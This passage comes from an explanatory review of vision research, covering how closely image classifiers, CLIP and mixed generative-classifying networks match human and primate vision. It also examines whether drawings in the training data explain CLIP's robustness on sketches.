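A number $\alpha$ sets the balance, from 0 for classifying only to 1 for generating only. The program rescales the generative part so that both have a comparable influence. The researchers trained 11 networks, increasing $\alpha$ in steps of 0.1, and compared them with people on six tests: the similarity of image patches, the glossiness of surfaces, uncertainty about ambiguous pictures, errors on altered photographs, cue-conflict images, and which parts of a photograph matter for recognition. On each test, a mixture came closest to people, with the best $\alpha$ ranging from 0.3 to 0.8 and usually falling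 between 0.5 and 0.6.

On cue-conflict images, the best mixtures had a shape bias of nearly 70%, well above that of an ordinary ResNet-50. The researchers' explanation is that texture in one small area can be enough to pick a label, but a model of whole pictures also has to account for how the areas fit together.

The failure of the purely generative network is less informative than it sounds, because the network never learned to name categories and was bound to do badly on tests that require a name. The researchers also report that shape bias kept rising with $\alpha$, so an intermediate balance did best on cue-conflict images only because they also considered accuracy. The results for glossiness and image similarity are better evidence for a mixture, because those tests don't require the network to name an object.

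Some of the benefit may also have a simpler source. Max Wolff and others, cited by Chang Ortega and colleagues, found that blurring the input to an ordinary classifier partly reproduces the human-like behaviour of generative models. The mixtures' errors on altered photographs were more human-like than those of either extreme, but less so than those of large image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which had far more varied training data.

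### Does scale help?

The most common way to improve a model is to make it larger and train it on more pictures. In the 2021 comparison of models with people, the models with very large training sets did best on altered pictures. This is good evidence that scaled-up models are more robust, but it doesn't show that size itself was responsible, because larger training sets usually also contain more kinds of picture.

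Some vision scientists think that scaling has stopped making networks more like primates. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, accept that for years the more accurate networks also agreed better with people and with recordings from monkeys' brains. They argue that this trend has now levelled off or reversed, based on three comparisons:

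- The first used a network's activations to predict how neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in object recognition, respond to pictures. The best predictions improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then got worse as accuracy rose further.
- The second used recordings made while monkeys looked at different places in a photograph, and found a similar reversal. EVA-02, a very accurate network from 2023, matched the neurons no better than a small network from 2019.
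- The third compared the parts of photographs that people marked as useful for recognition with the parts that most affected each network's answer. The best match came from a ResNet-50 with adversarial training. More accurate networks matched people less well and relied more on things such as backgrounds and watermarks.

Linsley and his colleagues make a good case that a network's accuracy on ImageNet is no longer a useful guide to how closely it resembles primate vision. However, their trend lines follow the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy, so they don't describe every large model. How well a network predicts neurons' responses is also an uncertain measure of shape recognition, since networks can predict some brain signals almost as well from scrambled textures as from the objects themselves.

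The argument is also compatible with larger models being more robust. A model can use a watermark to identify an ImageNet photograph and still recognise more sketches than its predecessors, because it has learned from more drawings. Such a model is more useful for labelling images correctly, though it may be less useful for understanding human vision.

The decline doesn't seem inevitable either. Harmonisation, a method from Linsley et al., trains a network to give weight to the parts of a photograph that people find useful. Networks trained this way made more human-like decisions and better predicted the activity of neurons.

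### What happens without drawings in the training data?

Alex Fang and colleagues had earlier found that CLIP's robustness came mainly from the kinds of picture in its training data. The number of pictures, the captions and the training loss had only a minor effect. CLIP's success on drawings may therefore reflect a general ability, or may just result from having been trained on drawings.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed pictures that closely resembled the test images from CLIP's training set. Accuracy fell by only 10.8% on ImageNet-Sketch and 4.8% on ImageNet-R, in relative terms. Millions of other drawings remained in the training set, so the result doesn't establish that CLIP can recognise drawings without training on them.

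Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) tried to remove all drawings and other renditions from the training data. They labelled thousands of web images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous cases, then trained classifiers to sort about 200 million more. They set a strict threshold for accepting an image as a photograph, which left 57 million images, about 98% of them correctly classified. They then trained CLIP from scratch on these images and on sets of the same size that mixed photographs and renditions. They also removed photographs from the drawing benchmarks and drawings from the photograph benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned tests.

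| Training set of 57 million pictures | Photographs | Drawings and other renditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP was less than half as accurate on renditions when its training data contained no drawings, although it was slightly more accurate on photographs. With training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures, models trained only on photographs reached about 40% of the ordinary models' accuracy on most rendition tests. Adding more photographs raised accuracy on drawings but didn't close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the gap to persist at larger scales. This is plausible, but they didn't test it at the scale of CLIP's original training set, which was several times larger than their largest.

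Photographs still helped, since models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings. This fits VGG-16's success on line drawings after its retraining built on layers trained only on photographs.

### Do other kinds of drawing help?

Training on paintings and clip art might also teach a model to recognise sketches, and training on sketches of cats might teach it to recognise sketches of dogs. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) tested both possibilities with small CLIP models. The training sets were of comparable size and differed only in which styles and classes they contained. Every model in the table classified the same sketches.

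| Training pictures | Accuracy on the test sketches |
| --- | --- |
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and sketches of some other classes on the answer list | 19.2% |
| Photographs and four other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of some other classes on the answer list | 28.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of classes not on the answer list | 36.9% |
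| Four other styles and sketches of the test classes themselves | 44.3% |

Adding clip art, paintings, infographics and quick doodles to the training data closed about 43% of the gap between the first row and the last. Adding sketches of unrelated things too raised this to 70%. Those models had never trained on a sketch of the objects they had to name, so the improvement shows that they generalised.

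Training on sketches of other classes on the answer list slightly reduced accuracy. Kempf and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut the model learned. If every sketch in training shows one of a few classes, being a sketch becomes evidence for those classes. A training set with sketches of cats but not dogs could therefore make a model more likely to label a sketched dog as a cat.

They also repeated the experiment with ordinary classifiers. Training on more varied styles helped these too, but CLIP did consistently better. They think this may be because captions contain richer information. Both kinds of model still needed varied pictures.

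Including drawings in the training data is a legitimate remedy, since people also grow up with drawings, but it may not prepare a model for the next unfamiliar style. The doodles in Kempf's experiment, made of a few rough strokes, are the clearest example. A model trained on photographs, four other styles and doodles of some classes recognised 50.7% of new doodles of those classes, but only 1.7% of doodles of the remaining classes, which it had seen in every other style. Doodles shared fewer intermediate features with the other styles, so learning about dogs from photographs and paintings did little to help the model recognise a doodle of a dog.
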